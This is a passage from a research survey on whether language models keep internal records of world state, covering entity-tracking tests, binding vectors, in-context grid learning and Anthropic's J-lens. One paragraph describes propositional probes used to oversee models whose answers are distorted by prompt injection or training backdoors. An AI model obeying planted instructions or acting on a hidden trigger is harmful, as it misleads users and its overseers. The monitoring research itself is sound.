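| One object or pair of objects in the game | 96.9% | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| The whole game scene | 53.8% | 9.7% | 11.3% |

The low score for all seven beakers is about what independent errors on single beakers would produce, since 0.755⁷ is 0.14.

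The final contents of a beaker were easiest to decode from the hidden states of the words that first described it, especially the colour word. This is possible because T5 and BART encode the whole text before continuing it, so each token's hidden state can include information from later tokens. In a GPT-style model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the hidden states for a beaker's first description can't reflect later changes to its contents.

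The researchers also edited the models' internal record of the beakers, as others later did with Othello boards. They took two texts with the same starting contents, one in which the first beaker had been drained and one in which the second had. They then replaced the hidden states for the second beaker's description in the first text with those from the second text. The mixed hidden states should represent a scene in which both beakers are empty, although they didn't come from any real text. T5's next instruction was consistent with that scene 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the rate rose from at most 20.4% to 57.7%.

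Most of the probe's errors were about things that had changed. On BART, it was wrong about 44.6% of the beakers that an instruction had touched, compared with 13.3% of the others. The error rate also rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four. In the game, the probe was least accurate about the layout of the rooms, such as whether the kitchen is east of the bedroom, which can depend on moves far apart in the text.

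Some of these errors may come from the probe. A BART decoder trained to write out the contents of all the beakers from the same hidden states got every beaker right 53.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. But the decoder, like any large probe, could have learned to follow the instructions itself.

### A test without shortcuts

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reexamined the beaker results. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In many others, the beaker ended up empty, which a model can infer from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without any tracking. These easy cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right on 86.8% of them but on only 3.1% of the rest. The edits had also involved only emptied beakers, so they don't show that the model tracks contents in the harder cases.

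Kim and Schuster therefore designed a test of what models answer instead of what probes can read. A text gives the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 instructions that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them. If Box 1 holds a rock, Box 2 holds an apple and the rock moves to Box 2, the model has to complete "Box 2 contains" with both objects and no others. The test blocks several shortcuts:

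- The objects are assigned to boxes at random, so it doesn't help to know where things usually are.
- No instruction simply empties a box, so the model can't ignore everything that came before it.
- In one version, the worked examples in the prompt use different objects and wording from the test, so the model can't copy a pattern of words.
- In another version, some instructions move the contents of a box without naming them, so the model has to know what was inside.

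The researchers also scored boxes separately by how many instructions had affected them, because a model can get an untouched box right just by copying. They compared the models with a guesser that chose objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the original contents. Only GPT-3.5 clearly beat the guesser, and it still got more than 25% of boxes exactly right after seven changes. All the GPT-3.5 versions had trained on large amounts of code, and all did better than the GPT-3 versions, which had trained mainly on text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) found the same link in openly available models. Kim and Schuster suggest that training on code encourages state tracking more strongly because a correct program depends on the current values of its variables.

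### Recent models and human readers

Code may matter less for ordinary stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested people and models on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. The task was to say where one object ended up. People named the right place 75.3% of the time, and chose it 79.3% of the time when given two options. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect, even on stories with four objects and four places. These are open models from 2024, so the best current models should handle such stories easily.

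The comparison with people isn't quite fair. Participants had 40 seconds to read a story and then answered from memory, while a transformer can attend to every word of the text as it answers. Kim and Schuster had no trouble with their own box task when they could reread the description.

The form of the test also made a large difference. One version compared the probabilities that a model gave to a right and a wrong ending. On this version, where chance is 50%, Pythia models improved from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The other version required the model to state the place. Models without instruction training did no better than chance at this, even though they already favoured the right ending in the comparison. Instruction training raised OLMo 2 models' scores on stating the place by up to 52 percentage points, but didn't improve their scores on the comparison.

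### How a model links a name to a place

Before a model can track changes, it has to keep the facts about different people separate. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives, the model has to represent which person goes with which country, as well as the people and countries themselves.

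They found that the model adds a label to each hidden state, which they call a binding vector. In simplified form, the hidden states for the first and second pair are

name: f(name) + b₁ or b₂

country: g(country) + c₁ or c₂

where f and g represent the name and the country themselves. The labels b₁ and c₁ belong together, as do b₂ and c₂. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

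This suggests a way to change where people live without changing a word of the text. Add c₂ − c₁ to the hidden state for France and subtract it from the one for Thailand:

| | Original | Countries' labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f(Alice) + b₁ | f(Alice) + b₁ |
| France | g(France) + c₁ | g(France) + c₂ |
| Bob | f(Bob) + b₂ | f(Bob) + b₂ |
| Thailand | g(Thailand) + c₂ | g(Thailand) + c₁ |
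| City given for Alice | Paris | Bangkok |
| City given for Bob | Bangkok | Paris |

Feng and Steinhardt estimated c₂ − c₁ by averaging over 500 texts to cancel out the particular countries. LLaMA 30B gave the answer in the text at least 99% of the time before the edit, and at most 3% of the time after they swapped the countries' labels. Swapping the names' labels instead had the same effect. Swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 97%, as expected, because the right pairs matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

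The labels aren't specific to where people live. In texts with three people, the researchers removed the labels, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then added labels taken from other tasks. Labels from texts about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for labels from the original task. Labels from a task with longer answers, based on short biographies, raised it to only 47%. With a shared system of labels, a model that can match labels for one kind of fact may be able to do so for another, which would help it answer new questions. Such labels could also help explain why GPT-3 could reverse an invented fact in its prompt but not one in its weights, since a matching pair can lead from the country to the person as easily as the other way round.

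*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten such tasks and found that labels based on the order of the pairs become unreliable in the middle of a long list. The models also use the name in the question and a more direct pointer to the answer.

### Following many swaps

Where Alice and Bob live never changes in these texts. Suppose instead that Ann holds a book, Bea a key and Cal a coin, and that they make four swaps: Ann with Bea, Bea with Cal, Ann with Cal, and Ann with Bea again. Ann ends up with the coin, Bea with the book and Cal with the key. A transformer that updated the scene after every swap would need about one layer per swap, just as it would need about one per move in an Othello game.

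Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, fine-tuned small models on up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They found no sign of step-by-step updating. Some models instead learned an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring rearrangements before applying them to anything. In the example it works like this:

1. The first two swaps together give Ann what Bea had, Bea what Cal had and Cal what Ann had.
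2. The last two swaps together happen to make the same rearrangement.
3. Doing it twice gives Ann what Cal had, Bea what Ann had and Cal what Bea had.

Each layer can double the number of steps it has combined. After layer l, the hidden state at step t covers the last 2ˡ rearrangements:

h(t, l) = a(t − 2ˡ + 1) ⋯ a(t)

Seven rounds are therefore enough for 100 rearrangements, since 2⁷ is 128.

Other models first used a shortcut, tracking whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which is easy for a transformer. An arrangement that takes an even number of swaps can never result from an odd number, so with three objects this rules out three of the six possible arrangements. These models then found the right one among the rest by combining steps, as before.

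Two kinds of evidence support this account. The share of sequences for which a probe could read the final arrangement grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. When the researchers patched in hidden states from a different sequence, the stretch of early tokens that no longer mattered was longer at later layers. Even the order of the training data could affect which algorithm a model learned. Models using the shortcut usually failed sooner on long sequences, though all of them failed at some length beyond those they had trained on.

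For most of this process, the hidden states encode rearrangements that cover only some of the steps. They encode who has what only once the rearrangements cover all the steps. A probe for the book's current owner would therefore fail in the early layers, even in a model that tracks the book perfectly.

### Gathering the facts when the question comes

Li and colleagues left open whether models use these algorithms for ordinary language. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined general-purpose models on the box test without fine-tuning and found something quite different.

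The researchers trained probes on CodeLlama 13B's activations at the last word before the answer, after the question has named a box. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in, and another predicted only whether the object was in the named box. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. The second was right almost 90% of the time, with chance at 50%. The researchers also couldn't read the current contents of boxes from the model's activations at the instructions that changed them. The model apparently keeps no running record of the boxes and collects the contents of one box when asked about it.

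The difference from the swaps may lie in the wording. An instruction such as "put the watch into Box 1" names the object, so the model can find it later by looking back. A swap doesn't name the objects that move. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems in a similar way. In its easiest class, facts never change after the text states them, and in the next, each update gives the new value outright. The harder classes include updates whose result depends on the previous value.

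Looking back works well for objects that are put into a box, but less well for objects that are taken out. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks a removed object as removed, regardless of the box. When they erased this mark at the object's name, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect. Despite Kim and Schuster's precautions, their original test allowed this shortcut because each object exists only once, so a model that removes it from every box always gets the right answer.

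The researchers then wrote texts in which this shortcut fails. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Text | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from one box, and another puts it into a different box | 62% | 1% |

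The first case is a little unfair, since a person might also wonder what the instruction meant. In the second case, which has a clear answer, erasing the mark corrected about three quarters of each model's errors. This is good evidence that the mark causes them.

A model that tracks objects this way, without reducing the text to a fixed record, can still look up whatever a new question needs. But to answer a question about the whole scene, such as which box now holds the most objects, it would have to work out the contents of every box at once, and an error in the rule for removing objects would affect them all.

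### Keeping only what the goal requires

A model's reason for reading a text could also determine what it represents. In the 2024 paper *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung gave models a planning task called REPLACE. The prompt describes a row of containers, their current contents and the contents they should have at the end. The model has to list the moves: step left or right, pick something up, or put it down.

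In one of their examples, the agent stands at a basket that contains a creature and a letter, and the letter shouldn't be there. A crown lies in the last container, where it belongs. The researchers distinguish three levels of detail that a model could keep:

- The most general keeps everything needed to predict what any sequence of moves would do, including where the crown is.
- A narrower one keeps how much each possible move would help or hurt in reaching the goal.
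- The narrowest keeps only what determines the best next move, here that the agent should pick up the letter in front of it.

A model with the general version could answer many questions about the scene, while a model with only the narrowest version could make a perfect plan but be unable to say where the crown is. The narrowest version is close to next-token coarsening, except that states count as the same when they have the same best move, instead of the same set of legal moves.

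Li, Cao and Cheung trained probes for all three levels on the hidden states that Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models used to predict the next move. The models that did reasonably well at the task, whether through fine-tuning or better original training, tended to keep what the goal required and drop other details of the scene. Models that did little better than chance kept none of the three levels well.

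The researchers suspect that Othello-GPT's internal board has the same explanation, because most of the board can be recovered from the set of legal moves. That can't fully explain it, since probes can also recover the state of discs that don't affect the next move. Othello-GPT may have needed those discs for later moves, whereas a crown that is already in place never affects the plan.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a model may represent too little of a scene to answer an unexpected question. But it concerns the hidden state when the model chooses a move. The description of the crown is still in the prompt, and Tang and colleagues' findings suggest that a model could retrieve it if asked. A direct test would interrupt the plan and ask where the crown is. Losing this information from the hidden state would be more serious in a recurrent network, which can't look back at the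 prompt.

### Reading whole statements from hidden states

Binding vectors make it possible to read out who goes with what, as well as to change it. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) built probes that turn hidden states into complete statements. Take a text in which Greg lives in Italy and Laura in Japan. The readout has three steps:

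1. Simple probes go through the tokens and pick out the names and the countries.
2. For each country, the method compares its hidden state with that of each name, using only the directions that carry binding information. In this *binding subspace*, the states for Greg and Italy are similar, while those for Laura and Italy are not.
3. It joins each country to the most similar name, which gives LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Japan).

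Because the method finds names and countries separately and then pairs them, it doesn't need training examples of every combination. Probes trained on simple English sentences made from templates also worked on the same facts rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish.

The researchers scored the readout with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of statements in both the readout and the correct list by the number in either. If the text contains six facts and the probes produce five of them plus one false statement, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. The probes scored within 10% of what the model scored when asked for the facts directly.

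Asking is easier, so the probes are mainly of interest when a model's answers are unreliable. Feng and colleagues tested three such situations:

- In a *prompt injection*, text planted in the input tries to make the model disregard what it should do.
- A *backdoor* is a behaviour hidden in the model by earlier training, which makes it answer wrongly when a certain trigger appears.
- With *gender bias*, the model's answer follows a stereotype about who does which job instead of what the text says.

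In all three, the model's answers didn't fit the text, but the statements decoded from its hidden states still did. The researchers conclude that models often represent a text correctly and then answer incorrectly, which would make such probes useful for overseeing the models.

The conclusion is plausible for these texts, but they are a favourable case. The researchers listed all the kinds of facts and their possible values beforehand, so the method can't reveal a kind of fact they left out. The text also states each fact outright, and the probes read it from the words that state it. A correct readout therefore shows that the model encoded the sentence about Greg and went wrong later, but it doesn't show that the model inferred anything the text left unsaid. If Greg then moved to Japan and Laura took over his old flat, the model might not combine these changes until someone asked about them,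 and the probes could still give Italy as Greg's location.

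## Grids learned from the prompt: structure that is encoded but not used

In the box and story tests, the text says where things are or how they move. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave language models a layout that the prompt never describes. They placed 16 common words at random on a 4-by-4 grid and took a random walk over it, moving each time to a word directly above, below, left or right. The prompt contained only the words visited, in order. One corner of such a grid might look like this:

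| | | |
|---|---|---|
| city | ink | toy |
| air | baby | zoo |
| wing | cat | jam |

A walk could then read "toy, ink, city, air, baby". Nothing in ordinary text puts "ink" between "toy" and "city", so the model can learn this only from the prompt, with no change to its weights.

The researchers ran these walks through Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged each word's hidden states over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the model had processed enough of the walk, the plot looked like the grid. Structure learned in training sometimes remained alongside the new layout. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two strongest directions still showed the usual order of the week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two.

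### Two measures of the grid

Dirichlet energy measures how close together the hidden states of neighbouring words are:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average hidden state for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy would also be zero if all the words had the same hidden state, so Lepori and colleagues divide it by the sum of squared distances over all pairs. They also use distance correlation, which compares the distance between two words' hidden states with the number of steps between them on the grid.

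Suppose a row has just three words, "city", "ink" and "toy", and each word's hidden state is a single number. The table shows the distances between these numbers when they follow the order of the row and when they don't.

| Hidden states of city, ink, toy | city–ink | ink–toy | city–toy | Normalized energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1 + 1) / 6 = 0.33 | 1 |
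| 0, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (4 + 1) / 6 = 0.83 | −0.5 |

Low energy and high correlation therefore both indicate that the hidden states reflect the layout. The energy depends only on whether neighbours in the layout have hidden states that are close together, while the correlation also depends on whether distant words have hidden states that are far apart.

Park and colleagues found that the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a valid next word. They took this to mean that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They also tried moving the current word to another cell by changing its hidden state along the two main directions. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new cell 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the edit. Changing three directions raised the 57% to 68%.

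### A map or a list of pairs

Arditi (2026) points out in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that a model can continue a walk without a map by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating the word that came next. If "ink" followed "toy" once, "ink" is always a valid step from "toy".

Transformers can do this with two kinds of attention head, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position after it. Induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word the last time it appeared. When Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, the probability on valid next words fell from about 90% to about 40%, but the plot still looked like the grid. Switching off 32 random heads reduced that probability only to about 85%.

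The grid shape could be a by-product of the previous-token heads, which mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it. In a random walk, the word before is always a neighbour. To test whether this mixing is enough to produce a grid, Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, the words formed a clear grid.

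*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication by the blogger jackransome, suggests that the grid is more than a by-product. Removing three directions that carried most of the layout lowered the probability on valid next words from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no effect. The model therefore uses something in those directions, but it may not use them as a map. The same directions also help to tell the 16 words apart, and copying pairs depends on recognizing the current word.

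### When the answer comes a few tokens later

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use the grid for anything besides immediately continuing the walk. They studied four open models (Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion) on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. For each model and layout, they chose the prompt length at which the hidden states best matched the layout.

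In the first experiment, the task was still to give a valid next word. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to write an answer marker before the next word. Only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer.

The models reliably gave a valid word in the first version but often failed to in the second, even when the prompts were lengthened to 1,500 words. The hidden states reflected the layout equally well in both versions.

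Pair copying offers a simple explanation. When the model continues the walk directly, the last token is a word on the grid, and the induction heads can look up what followed it earlier. After the formatting tokens, the last token is a marker with no neighbours on the grid, so the model would first have to retrieve the last word of the walk and then look up its neighbours. If this is right, the models may not have been using the grid as a map even when they succeeded. Lepori and colleagues did not test this explanation.

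### Two cells down

In the second experiment, the model had to answer a new question about the layout. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, without stating it in words, and then a new word to apply it to. If the rule is "two cells down", the examples might pair "ink" with "cat" and "toy" with "jam", and the correct answer for "city" is "wing". These pairs never appear side by side in the walk, so the model can't copy the answer. The researchers also tested a rule of one cell down and, on the larger grid, a rule that combined two steps in one direction with one step in another.

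The open models did poorly. On the 4-by-4 grid, they were right about 40% of the time with both the one-step and the two-step rule, which is less impressive than it sounds. Under the one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour of the given word, so a model could pick one of the word's neighbours at random. The chance of being right is 1/2 for a word with two neighbours, 1/3 with three and 1/4 with four. Averaged over the 12 words that have another word below them, this comes to

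(2 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/4) / 12 = 1/3.

On the 5-by-5 grid, the same strategy gives 31.2%, and on the lines a little over 50%.

Matsutani and colleagues describe a different shortcut that the two-step rule allows. Only eight words on the 4-by-4 grid have a word two cells below them, and the prompt gives six of those pairs as examples. The examples use 12 words and the question uses a 13th, which leaves three. A model that guesses among those three will be right 33% of the time without knowing anything about the layout. Most of the 40% accuracy could come from such guesses.

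Lepori and colleagues checked several other explanations for the failure:

- The models might not have understood the rule. When the prompt listed each word with its coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models got more than 75% right on the 4-by-4 grid.
- They might have needed a longer walk. With 1,500 words, Gemma 3 27B did no better.
- They might not have realized that the examples had anything to do with the walk. The researchers put three worked tasks before the question, all on the same 5-by-5 grid with the same words, but the models still did poorly.

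A word such as "ink" can have a different hidden state in the examples than in the walk. The researchers measured the energy separately in each part of the prompt, and the hidden states of the example words reflected the grid less well than those of the words in the walk. This suggests that the model encoded the layout while reading the walk but did not fully carry it over to the words it needed for the rule.

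Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert for these tasks, meaning decodable but unused. There is good evidence that the models fail mainly at using the layout, since their hidden states reflect it and the better models can apply the rule when given coordinates. The taxi model trained on random walks, by contrast, did use its map but often failed to track its position on it. "Inert" is slightly too strong, however, because the researchers did not test whether removing the grid from the hidden states made the answers worse. Some models also made many mistakes when given the coordinates, so part of their difficulty was in applying the rule itself.

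### What written reasoning adds

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to rely on a grid in its hidden states. It can go back to the walk, list each word's neighbours and work from the list. Suppose that "city" is in the corner of the grid and that the rule pairs "ink" with "cat". The reasoning could go like this:

1. The neighbours of "city" are "ink" and "air". Their other neighbours are "toy", "baby" and "wing", so these are the words two steps away.
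2. Two routes lead to "baby", one through "ink" and one through "air", so it lies diagonally from "city". Only one route leads to each of "toy" and "wing", so these lie in a straight line.
3. Since "city" and "ink" are neighbours, their answers must be neighbours too. "Wing" is next to "cat" and "toy" isn't, so the answer is "wing".

On a line, there are never more than two words exactly two steps away, and no diagonals to rule out.

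Lepori and colleagues gave the task to four closed reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Many of them did much better than the open models, and some did reasonably well on the lines with the one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy fell sharply on the grids.

Both Gemini models were at or near perfect accuracy when the prompt gave the coordinates, so the rule wasn't the obstacle. The researchers then asked these two models to describe the structure behind a walk. Both usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. An answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong cells. When the prompt included the size of the grid and an explanation that the examples mapped one position to another, the closed models did better but still made mistakes.

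Reasoning didn't always help in these tests. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised Flash's accuracy substantially. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without reasoning Flash had to rely on its hidden states, which may have been more accurate than its written reasoning. Nobody outside Google can check this, because Flash's hidden states aren't public.

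### Worked examples from other grids

Matsutani and colleagues got models to use the layout more without training them. They put as many as 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with a walk, examples of the two-step rule and a correct answer. Every demonstration had its own arrangement of words, so it gave no information about the grid in the question.

Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in all three of the most closely studied Qwen3 models, which have 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also rose when the demonstrations used a layout with a different shape from the question's. Yet the hidden states for the walk in the question encoded its grid about as well with 32 demonstrations as with none, so better encoding can't explain the improvement.

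The researchers tested whether the models were using the grid by repeatedly erasing the directions from which a probe could read it, then comparing the damage with the damage from erasing random directions. The extra damage from erasing the grid was larger when the prompt included demonstrations, so the models were relying on the grid more, though still only in part. With demonstrations, the words in the rule examples also reflected the grid better, which is where Lepori and colleagues had found it weakest.

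Much of the improvement apparently came from the demonstrations teaching the Qwen3 models to rule out words that already appeared in the examples. When the researchers shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys the information about neighbours, the models did almost as well. To test whether the models also used the layout, the researchers looked at cases where a model chose one of the three words left on the 4-by-4 grid after elimination. With demonstrations, its choice was right more often than the 33% expected from guessing, so elimination can't explain all of the improvement.

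The evidence is clearer for newer closed models, which performed best on the new question. GPT-6.1-Terra, with reasoning turned off, passed 80% with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered accuracy for it, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, so all three models must have been using information about which words were neighbours. They might still have worked from remembered pairs instead of a grid. The researchers couldn't test this by erasing the grid, as they did in open models, because they couldn't examine the closed models' hidden states.

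## Which internal representations a model can report

The grid experiments did not explain why a model can use only some of the information in its hidden states to answer a new question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) propose that the widely usable information lies along directions tied to words the model could say. They tested this mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

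### Directions for words

Unlike a probe, the team's method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, needs no labelled examples, because it starts from the effect of a hidden state on later output:

1. Take the hidden state h at some layer and token, and imagine changing it very slightly.
2. Calculate how this would change the final hidden states at that token and all later ones. For tiny changes the relation is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it.
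3. Average these matrices over many tokens and 1,000 short texts. The average, J, keeps the effects that hold across contexts and loses those specific to one context.
4. Multiply J by W, the matrix that turns a final hidden state into a score for every token.

Each row of WJ is a direction v for one token, and v · h roughly measures how strongly h disposes the model to say that token, now or later. Ranking the tokens by this score gives a list of words for any point in the text. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

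The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network and only predict the next token in the last few layers, so the researchers concentrate on the layers in between.

### Separating and editing the J-space

There are more tokens than dimensions in the hidden state, so with enough word directions one could build any hidden state at all. To get a meaningful subset, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time. They look for the closest approximation

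h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with no aᵢ below zero,

where k is usually 25 or less. All the sums of this kind make up the J-space. The sum closest to h is its part inside the J-space, and the remainder is its part outside. The inside part never explains more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

The main edit swaps the amounts of two word directions in h. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" are perpendicular and have length 1, and h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". After the swap, h contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest of h is unchanged. Real word directions overlap, so the method first works out both amounts together. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed Claude's answer about the legs from 8 to 6.

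### Content inside and outside the J-space

When researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list of words in its J-space just before the answer. After they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". The J-space therefore influences the answer and doesn't just record a choice made elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers.

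The method picks directions for their effect on words, so it isn't surprising that they affect which word Claude says. Comparing them with content outside the J-space is more informative. For each concept, the researchers averaged the hidden states just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split the result into the parts inside and outside the J-space, scaled both to the same size and repeated the swap with each. They ran a similar test on the unspoken middle step in 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider.

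| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, a swap succeeded if the new item was among Claude's five most probable answers. In the two-step test, the new answer had to be the most probable. For the last row, the researchers also reset the relevant word directions to their original values in every layer. This removed most of the remaining effect, so the outside part had worked largely by re-creating the word inside the J-space. Yet the inside part made up only 6% to 7% of the concepts' variance in the naming test and 10% to 15% in the two-step test.

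The two-step result is the stronger one, because nothing in the method guarantees that Claude reasons with the directions it uses for speech. Swapping the middle step worked earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

Claude can also change the contents of its J-space on request. While it copied a sentence about a painting and silently worked out 3² − 2, the lists showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Content outside the J-space changed much less in response to instructions. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lists. A probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly responded to this instruction, although it responded strongly to real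 Python code. Claude's control over its J-space is crude, however, because merely mentioning a concept put it there almost as often as asking Claude to concentrate on it, and telling Claude not to think about it made little difference.

### One edit, several questions

The experiment most relevant to this report's question tests whether several skills use the same representation. The researchers made the same edit, replacing "France" with "China", in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

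The swap made the intended answer the most probable in 76 of 192 trials, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. The evidence for flexible use is strong for countries but patchy for the other categories. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that don't match the number words.

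### Using a fact without having it in words

Some skills depend on a fact without needing it in the J-space. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" throughout the question. Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The passage was unedited, so Claude could have gone back to the Spanish words for both the continuation and the language question, but its answer to the language question followed the edit.

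A second experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, Claude has to know roughly how many characters fit on a line. It broke the lines in the right places, but its J-space contained almost no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there and Claude answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The swap had no effect on the line breaks, but there were hardly any numbers to swap during that task. The better evidence that Claude doesn't need these numbers to break lines is that it did so correctly when almost none were present.

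Grammatical tense behaves similarly. The researchers removed the J-space part from a probe for tense. A sentence in the past tense strongly activated the remaining probe, while the word "past" stayed far down the list. Claude still continued such passages in the right tense. The word "past" appeared when the question was about the time of the events.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words Claude was about to say. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but Claude could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

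A probe can therefore find a fact that the model uses for a practised skill, even when that fact is absent from the part of the hidden state that the model uses to report facts and answer new questions. Asking about the fact can bring it into that part, as happened with the line length.

### Boards, maps and stories

Gurnee and colleagues did not test a game board, a decoded map or timeline, or a record of who has what. The closest things they tested were line lengths, tense and facts about countries. Claude could answer that China is in Asia without using anything like the coordinates that probes find in Llama-2, so the paper does not show whether an internal map lies inside or outside the J-space.

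Researchers also can't simply run the J-lens on Othello-GPT, because the model's tokens are all moves and the lens would have no direction for "mine" or "yours". In a general-purpose model, they could split the decoded location of a city into the parts inside and outside the J-space, edit each part, and ask a new question about distance.

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) reports a related division in how a model represents characters in a story. Suppose a story describes Alice, who is tall, and then Bob. The tested model represents Alice's traits at the words about her and copies them to the words about Bob, along directions largely perpendicular to the originals. A linear probe can read her height in both places. The model uses both the original and the copy to work out who came after Alice or whether neighbouring characters' traits conflict. But it uses only the original to answer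 "Is anyone in the story tall?", even though that question is also in plain English.

### The limits of single words

Many concepts have no token of their own. In one test, the J-lens showed "black" where Claude was probably representing "blackmail". The researchers tried to fix this with a second method, which averages the hidden states from passages that stop just before a given word. This method can find directions for longer words, and swapping the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one changed Claude's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

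A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. "Greg", "Laura", "Italy" and "Japan" could all be in the J-space without showing who lives where. Propositional probes recover this from binding information. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the contents may have a structure their method can't detect. The J-space also seems to have little room for unrelated items, though nobody has tested whether a whole scene would fit. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were in the top 25 at any point, counting all the middle layers together.

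Anthropic published the paper with responses from outside researchers, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Neel Nanda, who worked on Othello-GPT's linear board and now leads a team at Google DeepMind. Nanda replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a shared working memory. Nanda thinks the J-space roughly approximates this memory, and expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. In some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, so the evidence from timing may not hold for every model.

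### The comparison with consciousness

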